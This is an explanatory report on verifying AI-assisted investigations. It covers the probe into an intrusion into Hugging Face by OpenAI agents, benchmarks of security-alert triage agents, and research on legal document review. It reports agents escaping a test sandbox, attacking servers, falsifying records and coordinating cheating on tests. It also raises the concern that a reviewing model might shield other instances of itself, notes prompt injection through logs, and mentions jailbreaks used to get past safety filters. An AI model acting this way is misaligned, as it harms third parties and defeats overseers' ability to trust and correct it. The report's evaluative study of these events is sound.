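The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages about the transcripts, which is more than 55 pages a day for each of three people over six days. The investigators could perhaps have read that much, but they could not have compared it all with the transcripts. The write-ups were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not have time on their last visit to read and use much of the analysis.

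Checking an excerpt against its source was also of limited use, because an analyst could confirm that a quotation was accurate and still misunderstand it. The agents wrote to each other in long strings of capitals and abbreviations, full of names they had invented. For a while, the investigators thought one recurring term meant a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of one that had directed much of the cheating.

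Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards on X that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". He also noted that a single analysis agent could take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, so it depended on its helper agents just as the investigators depended on it.

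Wijk and colleagues admit that in practice they had to defer substantially to the agents. This resembles automation bias, but the students in Skitka's flight simulator could have checked with a glance, while the investigators did not have time to check more than they did.

Readers of the published report can check even less. The private version for OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so that version paraphrases some of the others.

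### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

The most valuable check was on the choice of data. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains. The investigators did not know how much of the agents' activity this selection covered, and said so in their first report to OpenAI, on August 1.

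On their second visit, the outside investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the author for only three of those.

The method works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. Every message had an author, so if a message's author appears in none of the transcripts, a transcript is missing. Anthropic does not appear to have run a comparable test on its July search.

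Three out of 15 is 20%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. When OpenAI searched more thoroughly, it traced six of the same 15 messages to their authors, so the tracing agent had found at most half of the authors it could have found. The interval for six out of 15 runs from about 16% to 68%, which does not rule out that the set held most of the activity.

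OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. Of 2,000 sampled messages, about 300 were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI traced 25% of those to agents in the set. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, allowing for authors the search had missed. The sampling error for 300 messages is about five percentage points either way, so the first 285 or so transcripts held a minority of the attack-related activity.

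An AI agent did the tracing poorly, but the check still worked. When the agent failed to find an author, the data looked less complete than it was, so the investigators asked for more. A false match would have been more dangerous because it would have made the data look more complete than it was. But a person can test a claimed match by opening the transcript at the line the agent cites, which is far easier than testing a summary of an agent's motives.

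The result also changed what OpenAI provided. On August 3 the investigators had proposed collecting a broader set of data, but offered to continue with what they had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, which was faster. After the tracing tests, it invited them back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the selection rule was to include every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board's location. Applying it didn't require knowing in advance which steps of the attack were important.

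According to Greenblatt, the investigators' understanding of the incident changed greatly on that visit, when they first learned about the falsified records, the agent that coordinated much of the cheating, and how the projects fitted together. They reached a decent understanding of much of this on the final day.

Wijk and colleagues repeated the tracing test on the final set of about 1,300 transcripts. Of 100 random messages, the analysis agent found the author and the exact action for 93, found only the author for six, and could not trace one. They conclude that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their best estimate from the sample is 99%, and at 95% confidence the share is at least about 95%. The transcripts record only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many of them have gaps or end early. A separate estimate found that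 3 or 4% of the activity was lost when the agents' working environments restarted, which is consistent with that shortfall.

This measures completeness only for the main message board. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the software store took place there, but the investigators did not examine that figure carefully. They and OpenAI also found agents exchanging files outside the store. An agent that helped with the attack but never used the board would be missing from the sampled messages and, most likely, from the final set of transcripts.

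### Twenty exact times

The investigators also had to reconstruct when each action happened. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover them within the available time and computing budget. With help from analysis agents, the investigators wrote a program that looked for points in the transcripts where an agent saw the real time, such as in a server's reply. The program then estimated the times of the actions between those points by spacing them evenly.

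To test the program, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These results overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur in clusters, so most of the hidden ones had close neighbours.

The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The program had found times in the transcript for ten of them, and these were accurate to within seconds. The other ten lay between such points, and the program's estimates for them were accurate to within a few minutes. OpenAI's times came from outside the analysis, so an error by the agents that helped build the program could not have affected them. Still, ten good estimates out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%,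 and none of the ten was for an action near the beginning or end of a transcript, where the authors say some estimates may be off by hours.

A timing error of a few minutes doesn't affect the finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack during July 11, but it can affect findings about which agent did something first. In one case, the analysis placed an act of tampering before the message board existed. The investigators now think a wrong time, a misordered transcript or a mistaken classification caused this.

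### A reviewer that had taken part in the attack

Critics objected that the investigators had used GPT-5.6 Sol to review an attack in which other instances of the same model had taken part. They argued that the method would have failed if the model had been inclined to protect other agents.

Wijk and colleagues accept much of this. They write that they cannot rule out that the model lied to them or deliberately gave a misleading picture. It had cooperated at length with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged it to do more of the same. They noticed no specific lies but are not confident they would have.

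METR also had earlier reasons to be cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol. When it tested the model in June, METR (2026) counted as cheating any attempt to improve a result by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbade. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. A model that cheats on scored tests may also take shortcuts in an analysis that is not automatically scored and present the work as complete, though it will not necessarily falsify the analysis.

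The investigators reply that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, which is hard to dispute given the volume of text. But the critics objected to the choice of model, not to using AI at all. There were practical reasons for that choice. OpenAI paid for the use of its own models, and it gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters that had at first obstructed the work. It also guarded the agents' reasoning closely and would probably have refused to send the transcripts to a competitor. A model with publicly available weights could have run on OpenAI's own machines, though setting it up would have used some of the six days. If a different model had read even a few dozen transcripts, the investigators could have compared its accounts with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

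Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether the shared model caused the charitable summaries. About 95% of the agents under investigation were instances of the other, unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol may tend to treat any account it reads as true, in which case a different reviewer with the same tendency would have done no better.

The time limit was also a choice. The Decoder reports that in July METR said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, and that outside researchers should be able to run every model involved. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the attack. Their investigation did give the public basic facts sooner, as METR had said a narrower first investigation could.

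More time may not be enough for future investigations. Greenblatt argues that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is improving at helping people investigate them. He points out that the agents in this attack at least reasoned in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people. He bases his view largely on one very complicated incident, and the three investigators had little time to improve their methods between visits.

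METR had found weaknesses in AI agents' judgment before the attack. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to a summary by METR (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment or working out what an adversary was trying to do. Wijk and colleagues cite the report for its finding that agents are often unreliable and show poor judgment in analysis like theirs.

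The errors in the Hugging Face investigation follow the pattern that METR described in May, although the two reports are not independent evidence because METR produced or co-produced both. Finding the author of a message is tedious, and a person can verify the answer in a minute or two. The agents did this well enough to be useful, especially after the investigators improved the instructions. Deciding whether a pull request was an honest diagnostic test required the agents to be suspicious of the account they were reviewing, and two in a row were not.

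## Triage of security alerts

During the July attack, Hugging Face had no access to the agents' transcripts and had to rely on the traces the agents left on its machines. AI tools helped its security team notice the intrusion and reconstruct it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, a language model sorts the company's security data to separate real signals from daily noise, and a correlation between several such signals exposed the attack. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the company detected and contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it.

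The team then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours and estimates that such work would usually take days. Its disclosure does not include an error rate for the agents' work.

### What the alerts failed to convey

On July 27, 2026, Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. A summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives the number of actions on each day.

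| Day in July 2026 | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Escape from OpenAI's test environment, setting up a command channel |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Spread through Hugging Face's server clusters |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Internal network, use of stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, cleaning up |

About two thirds of the actions in the attack took place on the weekend. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the priority of the alerts as they should have. The security vendor Miggo explains that the priority was too low to page the on-call team, which delayed the response. By July 16 Hugging Face had changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

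The accounts disagree about what else went wrong. Noze writes that the signals were never correlated into a single picture during the attack, while Miggo writes that the AI tools correlated them properly and only the priority was wrong. Hugging Face's disclosure supports Miggo's account because it credits the correlation with exposing the intrusion, though the correlation may have come late. Either way, the tool had flagged relevant records, but while nobody looked at them, the low priority had much the same effect as not flagging them.

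On Saturday at 19:53 UTC the attacker gained full control of a server, and at 22:43 it used a single stolen credential to get administrator access to several clusters. The summary by noze doesn't give the time of the decisive alert, so it is unclear how much of this would have been prevented by paging someone promptly.

Hugging Face also had earlier warnings. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that over several days the company's defences blocked many attempts to trick its servers into making unauthorised requests, and nobody reacted. Monitoring systems often class blocked attempts as informational, and staff routinely ignore them. Kaspersky calls this a classic mistake, but it is easier to see afterwards. A large public platform probably blocks hostile requests every day, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of this attacker's actions failed.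 Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's description of having to correlate thousands of weak signals across several systems, with the few successful steps among thousands of failures.

The reconstruction corrected at least one large error, an undercount of the passwords, access keys and other secrets in the attacker's traffic. The attacker had compressed and scrambled this traffic, so a plain text search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that the team eventually recovered. The team used a language model to work out the encoding, then found the rest by searching the decoded traffic. An investigator who relied on the plain text search might have left stolen credentials in use.

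AI also caused a delay. The team first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, and ran it on its own machines. The company does not say how long the change took.

Some details of the reconstruction remain unsettled. Help Net Security, reporting on a review by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, says the attacker took three partial datasets of solutions to one benchmark, CyberGym. The July 27 timeline lists five datasets, with solutions to CyberGym and a second benchmark, ExploitGym. When noze wrote its summary, no outside forensic team had confirmed the company's account.

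### How a security operations centre works

Most large organisations have a security operations centre, in-house or outsourced, that monitors their networks for attacks. Computers, servers and network equipment send their logs to a central system, where detection rules flag any record that matches a suspicious pattern, such as repeated failed requests from one address. The resulting alert comes with little explanation.

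First-line analysts look up records related to each alert, such as what else the same user or machine did around that time, and then either close the alert or escalate it to more experienced colleagues. In many cases the detection rule has matched correctly but the activity is harmless, which analysts can recognise only if they know the organisation's routines. For example, a script that copies thousands of files at midnight could be part of a data theft or the weekly backup.

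*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes security operations centres where analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Closing a real alert is a more serious error than escalating a harmless one, because nobody may ever look at the closed alert again, whereas a needless escalation takes some of a colleague's time and will probably be corrected.

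This workload produces alert fatigue, in which checking too many false alarms leaves analysts overloaded and less attentive. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, summarise earlier research linking it to burnout and a greater risk of overlooking real threats. Attacks are also rare, which may make people more likely to overlook them, an effect researchers have studied in breast screening. In one earlier study cited by Thurner and colleagues, however, practitioners were less concerned about false alarms than about managers who focused on performance figures while analysts needed usable tools.

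A language model can summarise an alert and the records around it, explain an unfamiliar command, or turn an analyst's question into a search of the logs. It can also investigate an alert by itself and propose a verdict, and some systems let it close alerts without a person's approval.

These uses carry different risks. An analyst who asks what a command does can still see the command and look it up elsewhere. An omission from a summary is harder to notice. If an alert is wrongly closed automatically, nobody would normally find the mistake later.

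So far, analysts seem to have used language models mostly for safer tasks. Singh and colleagues studied ten months of queries that 45 analysts at one managed-security company sent to a language model, and Thurner and colleagues report that in 31% of these queries, analysts asked for help understanding commands. Researchers can't tell from the queries alone how often analysts acted on a wrong answer or whether they caught more attacks. To find out, researchers would also need to establish which alerts were real.

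### What practitioners expect to go wrong

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three specialists who attack their own organisation's systems to test them, and six managers or heads of security. All had used language models. In sessions averaging 79 minutes, the participants listed possible uses, drew a workflow for one of them, and then argued against their own design.

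Security staff named 15 uses for AI models, in six categories. Most of them valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising news about threats. A majority rejected using them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They complained that the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the particular organisation, but they put more blame on their centres' lack of preparation and people's tendency to over-rely on the tools.

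False alarms are the usual burden of triage, but the practitioners became more concerned about missed attacks as they considered delegating more work to a model. They feared that colleagues would accept its classifications and stop checking the alerts themselves. This automation bias would lead to omission errors, with analysts missing attacks because they never opened the alert rather than because they were exhausted.

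The interviews are evidence of what experienced people expect, but they did not measure missed attacks. The researchers also prompted part of the concern. After the open discussion, they showed each participant a list of five risks that included over-reliance, which they defined as a risk that could reduce human oversight. Participants also kept raising prompt injection, which was not on the list. In this attack, someone hides instructions to the model in text it will read. A log is an easy place to hide them because an attacker can often choose a file name or web address that the system will record.

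The practitioners still wanted to adopt the tools, and said competitive pressure left them few alternatives. If a rival can process the same alerts with fewer people, a centre may adopt an AI tool before anyone has measured how many attacks it misses.

### How often triage agents close real alerts

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network, including an attack, through a working monitoring system. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. An agent received the alerts one at a time and had to close or escalate each one. It could search the surrounding records but did not have the correct answers.

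The researchers tested five common ways of organising such an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest ran up to three searches and answered in one pass. Another searched step by step, using each result to choose the next search. A third ran three separate investigations and took a majority vote. The remaining two reviewed their own verdicts, one by criticising them and the other by writing and answering questions to check them. The last row of the table shows AIDA, which the researchers designed afterwards. The counts are calculated from the rates they published.

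| Method | Attack alerts wrongly closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 91 | 1 |
| Step by step | 116 | 15 |
| Majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-criticism | 115 | 65 |
| Checking questions | 158 | 69 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 |

The five common methods wrongly closed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The agent with checking questions used more than six times as much text per alert as the one-pass agent but missed far more attacks.

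Much of the problem was how the agents interpreted empty searches. When the step-by-step agent's searches returned no records, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Across the five methods, the agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

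Self-review made the verdicts worse. The self-criticising agent changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. The agent with checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. Self-criticism mostly turned closures into escalations, which raised the number of escalated harmless alerts from 8 to 65. The checking questions changed verdicts about equally often in each direction, and the number of escalated attack alerts fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, the self-criticising agent had found no new record and only reinterpreted what it had already read.

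Separate investigations were somewhat better at catching attacks that others had missed. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five methods and the other 26 by none. If the methods' errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts, so the methods, which all used GPT-4.1, tended to miss some of the same attacks. A centre that escalated every alert flagged by any of the five would also have sent its analysts 143 harmless ones.

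AIDA separates these roles. One agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A third makes the final decision or asks for more searches. It can close an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a sufficiently complete search, so an empty result is not enough by itself. The third agent corrected 31 wrong verdicts and overturned no correct ones. The system did almost as well with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, which suggests that how the work was organised mattered more than which model was used.

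These results probably overstate AIDA's advantage. The researchers designed it after studying how the other agents failed on the same 1,247 alerts, so they had in effect fitted it to the test data. The attack alerts are also very uniform. Scans of a web server produced 220 of the 225, and each of those 220 triggered one of two detection rules that no harmless alert in the sample triggered. A one-line instruction to escalate everything from those two rules would have caught all 220 with no false alarms, a better result than that of any agent in the table. Nobody could have known to write that instruction in advance, and it would fail on other networks, but its success here shows how narrow the test is.

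An agent can miss an alert without the attack going unnoticed, because a scan sets off dozens of alerts and an analyst who receives one of them can find the rest. The one-pass agent escalated 134 attack alerts, so a centre using it would have learned of the scanning. Closing a single alert about a stolen administrator account could be far more serious, but only two alerts in the sample involved an attacker gaining higher privileges, too few to show how well an agent handles them.

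Tsegai and colleagues compared the agents with one another and not with human analysts, so the benchmark can't show whether replacing a tired first-line analyst with any of these agents would increase or reduce the number of missed attacks. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may investigate better even with a simple method.

### Reconstructing a whole incident

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested work closer to Hugging Face's reconstruction. They gave 11 models 229 questions about 25 security incidents taken from training platforms for junior analysts. The models had to examine network recordings, copies of computer memory and suspicious files, and explain what the attacker had done. The researchers rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. For example, they replaced a question that assumed a scan had happened with one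 asking whether there was any evidence of one.

The best model answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, though many partial answers were good. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 87% of the questions correctly on easy incidents involving computer memory, but 33% on hard ones. Errors add up quickly because an incident had about nine questions on average. A model that got each question right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would complete fewer than four in ten incidents without a mistake.

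Hugging Face's agents had to answer many more than nine questions. A reconstruction with a few errors can still be very useful if they concern the order of minor events. But leaving a stolen credential off the list is dangerous, because the attacker could use it to return. The company also began replacing secrets more broadly as a precaution, so it did not depend on the list alone. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from misses when nobody has time to measure them.

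The newest models in this test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, did much better than older ones, and models released in 2026 would presumably do better still. GPT-5 rejected some of the tasks as policy violations, the same obstacle that delayed Hugging Face, and the researchers had to use a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules) to complete the test.

### Throughput against detection

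Analysts' workload alone is a poor measure of a triage agent, because an agent could reduce it to zero by closing every alert. Of the six systems tested by Tsegai and colleagues, the majority-vote agent passed the fewest alerts to people, 8.5% of the total, but it also closed more than half of the attack alerts.

AIDA forwarded 230 alerts (18.4%), compared with 135 for the one-pass agent. Of the 95 additional alerts, 84 were attacks. This makes the extra alerts well worth reviewing, but the result depends on a sample in which 18% of the alerts were attacks.

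A centre might instead receive 20,000 alerts a day, two of them from real attacks. This base rate of 0.01% comes from the large operation that Ndichu and colleagues cite. The calculation assumes that both systems keep their error rates from the test.

| Per day | One pass | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated (of 2) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 20 | 235 |

AIDA would catch about three more attack alerts every four days than the one-pass agent, but analysts would have to read about 215 more false alarms each day. At ten minutes each, those would take about 36 hours a day, the work of between four and five full-time analysts. The one-pass agent's false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it rests on a single false alarm, and the true rate could be several times higher. The extra work could easily be worthwhile if one missed alert led to a breach like Hugging Face's.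 With either system, people would still be spared nearly all of the 20,000 alerts.

The low base rate also makes some common measures almost useless. In the same centre, a tool that closed every alert would be right, and so agree with a perfect analyst, 99.99% of the time, but it would miss every attack. High agreement with human analysts and short handling times are therefore weak evidence that a triage tool is safe. A centre needs to know what share of real attacks the tool escalates.

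The number of misses also depends on what analysts do with the time the tool saves. They could investigate the remaining alerts more thoroughly or reopen some of the closed ones. A managed-security company could instead give each analyst more customers, and the competitive pressure that Thurner and colleagues heard about makes this likely. Total misses could then rise even if the tool were more accurate than a tired person, because people would catch fewer of its mistakes. Neither the interviews nor the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues followed a centre over time, so they don't show how the saved time is used.

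They also did not test what analysts do when a tool gives them a wrong verdict. That would require an experiment like Skitka's with analysts and security alerts. Many centres can already run part of it when their own specialists stage a mock attack, because they know which alerts are real. They can count how many of those alerts the tool closed and how many the analysts closed after reading its advice, and measure how long the rest waited before anyone looked at them. The waiting time deserves as much attention as the verdicts, since Hugging Face's tools had flagged the attack but the alert's low priority delayed the response.

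## Document review in lawsuits and regulatory inquiries

Since the 1980s, researchers have measured what lawyers' document searches miss, partly because lawyers may have to defend their searches in court. In American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests, a process called discovery. Government agencies make similar demands in inquiries such as reviews of large mergers. Lawyers call a document that meets the request "responsive," which here means the same as "relevant."

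Under the federal rules described in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), a lawyer must certify each response after a reasonable inquiry, and an incomplete response counts as a failure to respond. Courts must also limit requests whose burden outweighs their likely benefit, so a search has to be reasonable but not perfect. If a party produces too little, the judge may tell the jury it can assume the missing documents would have hurt that party. Producing too much is also risky. In 2010 a federal court in West Virginia found that a company had lost the right to keep some communications with its lawyers confidential, partly because it had over-produced documents by more than 30%.

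After a huge search of White House emails, Baron, a lawyer at the US National Archives, looked for research on which search methods worked better for legal purposes and found little evidence (Baron, 2007). This led to the Legal Track of TREC, a yearly event at which research teams test search methods on shared collections of documents. By 2010, judges were already ruling on how effective search technology was, according to *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010).

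### Lawyers who overestimated their own search

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a collection of almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into word searches in an IBM system called STAIRS. The lawyers judged the results and could ask for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents. For the 40 requests the researchers scored, the searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents.

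To estimate recall, the researchers took random samples from parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. The researchers did not sample the rest of the collection, so the true recall may have been even lower than 20%.

Recall was low mainly because nobody could predict the words people had used. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but many documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". People who criticised what had happened wrote "accident", while those involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to use euphemisms. The search was therefore more likely to miss documents written by the people involved, which an investigator would most want to read. In another search, the researchers found one device under five different names and were still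 finding more when they ran out of time after 40 hours.

Searchers missed more relevant documents when they added required words to shorten a long list of results. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each useful word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. A search that requires five such words then has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of finding a given relevant document.

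The lawyers did not notice what the searches had missed because they saw only the documents that were found, and 79% of those were relevant. They knew the case well, but when they ran five of the searches themselves, their average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals. The difference was not statistically significant.

Salton (1986), a leading researcher on text search, objected that the searchers could have raised recall by searching more broadly or using the system's ranking feature, and accepting more irrelevant results. This defence of word searches is reasonable, but the lawyers had no reason to broaden the search while they believed they already had 75% of the relevant documents.

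### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review reduces the need to guess words, because a program learns from examples instead. The term covers several methods, but a typical review has four steps:

1. People read some of the documents and label each one relevant or irrelevant.
2. A model learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
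3. People review the documents at the top of the ranking. In a version called continuous active learning, their decisions also retrain the model as they work, so a document that uses an unexpected word can help it find others like it.
4. The team applies a stopping rule. It may stop when new relevant documents become rare or when its estimate of recall reaches a target.

A team from the University of Waterloo used this approach at TREC in 2009, on 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. For four requests, the team found and labelled about 12,500 documents through ordinary searches, at 22 seconds each. It then reviewed about 50,000 more in the order the model ranked them, at 3 seconds each. Both steps together took 118 hours. Reading the whole collection for one request at 22 seconds a document would have taken about 5,100 hours.

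Labeling mistakes can make the model less accurate, and a team that stops reviewing too early leaves relevant documents unread. The model may also give a low rank to a document that resembles none of the examples, so the review can still miss documents that use euphemisms.

### Comparisons with manual review

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) used documents from the US Justice Department's inquiry into Verizon's purchase of MCI, another telecommunications company. In the original review, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per item.

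About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each read the same random sample of 5,000 documents. Two companies also ran their classification software on the full collection. The researchers used the original review as the standard, although they warned that it did not reliably show which documents were relevant. A senior Verizon lawyer then resolved the new teams' disagreements over 1,487 documents. Grossman and Cormack later used those results as a second standard. The last two figures in the first row of the table are calculated from the published counts.

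| Reviewer | Recall (original review as standard) | Precision (original review as standard) | Recall (senior lawyer's standard) | Precision (senior lawyer's standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lawyers | – | – | 22.6% | 44.3% |
| Team A | 48.8% | 19.7% | 77.1% | 60.9% |
| Team B | 53.9% | 18.3% | 83.6% | 55.5% |
| System C | 45.8% | 27.1% | – | – |
| System D | 52.7% | 29.5% | – | – |

The choice of standard changes the teams' recall by about 30 percentage points, far more than any difference between people and software. The second standard favours the two teams because it is built from their decisions, and any document that both teams rejected counts as irrelevant. It can't be used to score the software, because one of the systems had learned partly from the same decisions. The original lawyers score poorly on it, perhaps because they applied a narrower definition of relevance.

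Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the software was at least as accurate as a second human review on every measure. This overstates its recall, because System C found fewer of the documents the original lawyers had marked relevant than either new team did. The software's decisions matched the original lawyers' on about 83% of documents, compared with 76% and 72% for the teams, but a program that marked everything irrelevant would have matched them on 90% of the sample. The software also scored better than the teams on measures that correct for chance, so it was probably about as good as a new team at reproducing the original lawyers' choices, and much cheaper.

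Grossman and Cormack compared assisted and manual review on five requests for the Enron documents. The assisted results came from the Waterloo team and H5, a commercial firm. The manual results came from law students and professional reviewers, who judged samples of about 7,000 documents per request. Grossman and Cormack used these samples to estimate how well the reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

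| Request | Assisted recall | Manual recall | Assisted precision | Manual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
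| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

Assisted review produced far fewer false alarms on four of the five requests, and people read only about 2% of the collection. Its effect on missed documents is less certain. It found many more relevant documents on two requests and about as many on the other three, and the difference in average recall was not statistically significant.

The method used to determine the correct answers may have favored the assisted teams. The manual reviewers' decisions counted as correct unless a participating team appealed, in which case a senior lawyer made the final decision. While working, the teams could also ask that lawyer what counted as relevant. Grossman and Cormack reply that the manual reviewers had more detailed written guidance, and that any manual review errors that no team appealed made manual review look better than it was.

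The choice of teams is a more serious limitation. The researchers picked two of the eleven participants because they expected those two to show that assisted review could do better, and Cormack himself worked on the Waterloo entry. The study is therefore good evidence of what skilled teams can achieve with this kind of software, but not of what a typical law firm would achieve.

### Error or difference of opinion

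Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers by overlap, the number of documents that both call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. In the Verizon study, the two later teams overlapped by 28% with each other and by about 16% with the original lawyers. In an earlier study by Voorhees, professional analysts overlapped by 42% to 49%. Voorhees estimated that a search system could in practice achieve at most about 65% recall at 65% precision, because people agreed with one another no more closely than that.

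When reviewers disagree because of carelessness, a consistent tool can remove real misses. But they may also disagree because they have different views of what is relevant, in which case some of the misses that researchers count are not mistakes.

Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that manual reviewers had rejected but both an assisted team and the senior lawyer had called relevant. They judged 65% of the rejections to be plain errors, such as rejecting an email about shredding when the request was about destroying documents. They attributed another 31% to misreading the instructions and considered only 4% debatable. But the sample was likely to contain few debatable documents, because the assisted team and the senior lawyer had already agreed on all of them. The researchers also classified the rejections themselves.

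They defended the same view in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) describes opposing work by Webber, Chandar and Carterette, who suggested that judgments of relevance are inherently fuzzy. Both explanations are probably partly right. When a state archivist judged the same documents at different times, his decisions overlapped with his earlier ones by 60% to 81%, depending on the question. Most pairs of reviewers overlap much less, which suggests that people do hold different views, but the archivist's results also show that one person's judgment varies.

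Reviewers probably disagree less about what is relevant in a security investigation, where the question is often factual, such as whether an intruder used a particular password. They would still miss some relevant records through carelessness.

### Testing the discarded pile

When a review stops, most of the collection may remain unread. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share of the sample that is relevant is an estimate of the elusion rate, which is the share of all discarded documents that are relevant.

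Suppose that a review discards 900,000 documents and that a random sample of 3,000 contains no relevant ones. If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance of this result is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest share that is still compatible with the sample at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

Up to about 900 relevant documents may therefore remain among the 900,000. The 3 is an approximation that works for any large sample with no relevant documents. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed this kind of result in a 1983 medical article. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites that article in its work on checking searches.

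A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. A review that missed 900 relevant documents has a recall of 91% if it found 9,000 others, but only 25% if it found 300, even though the elusion test gave the same result. Lawyers should therefore report the number of relevant documents found along with the elusion rate.

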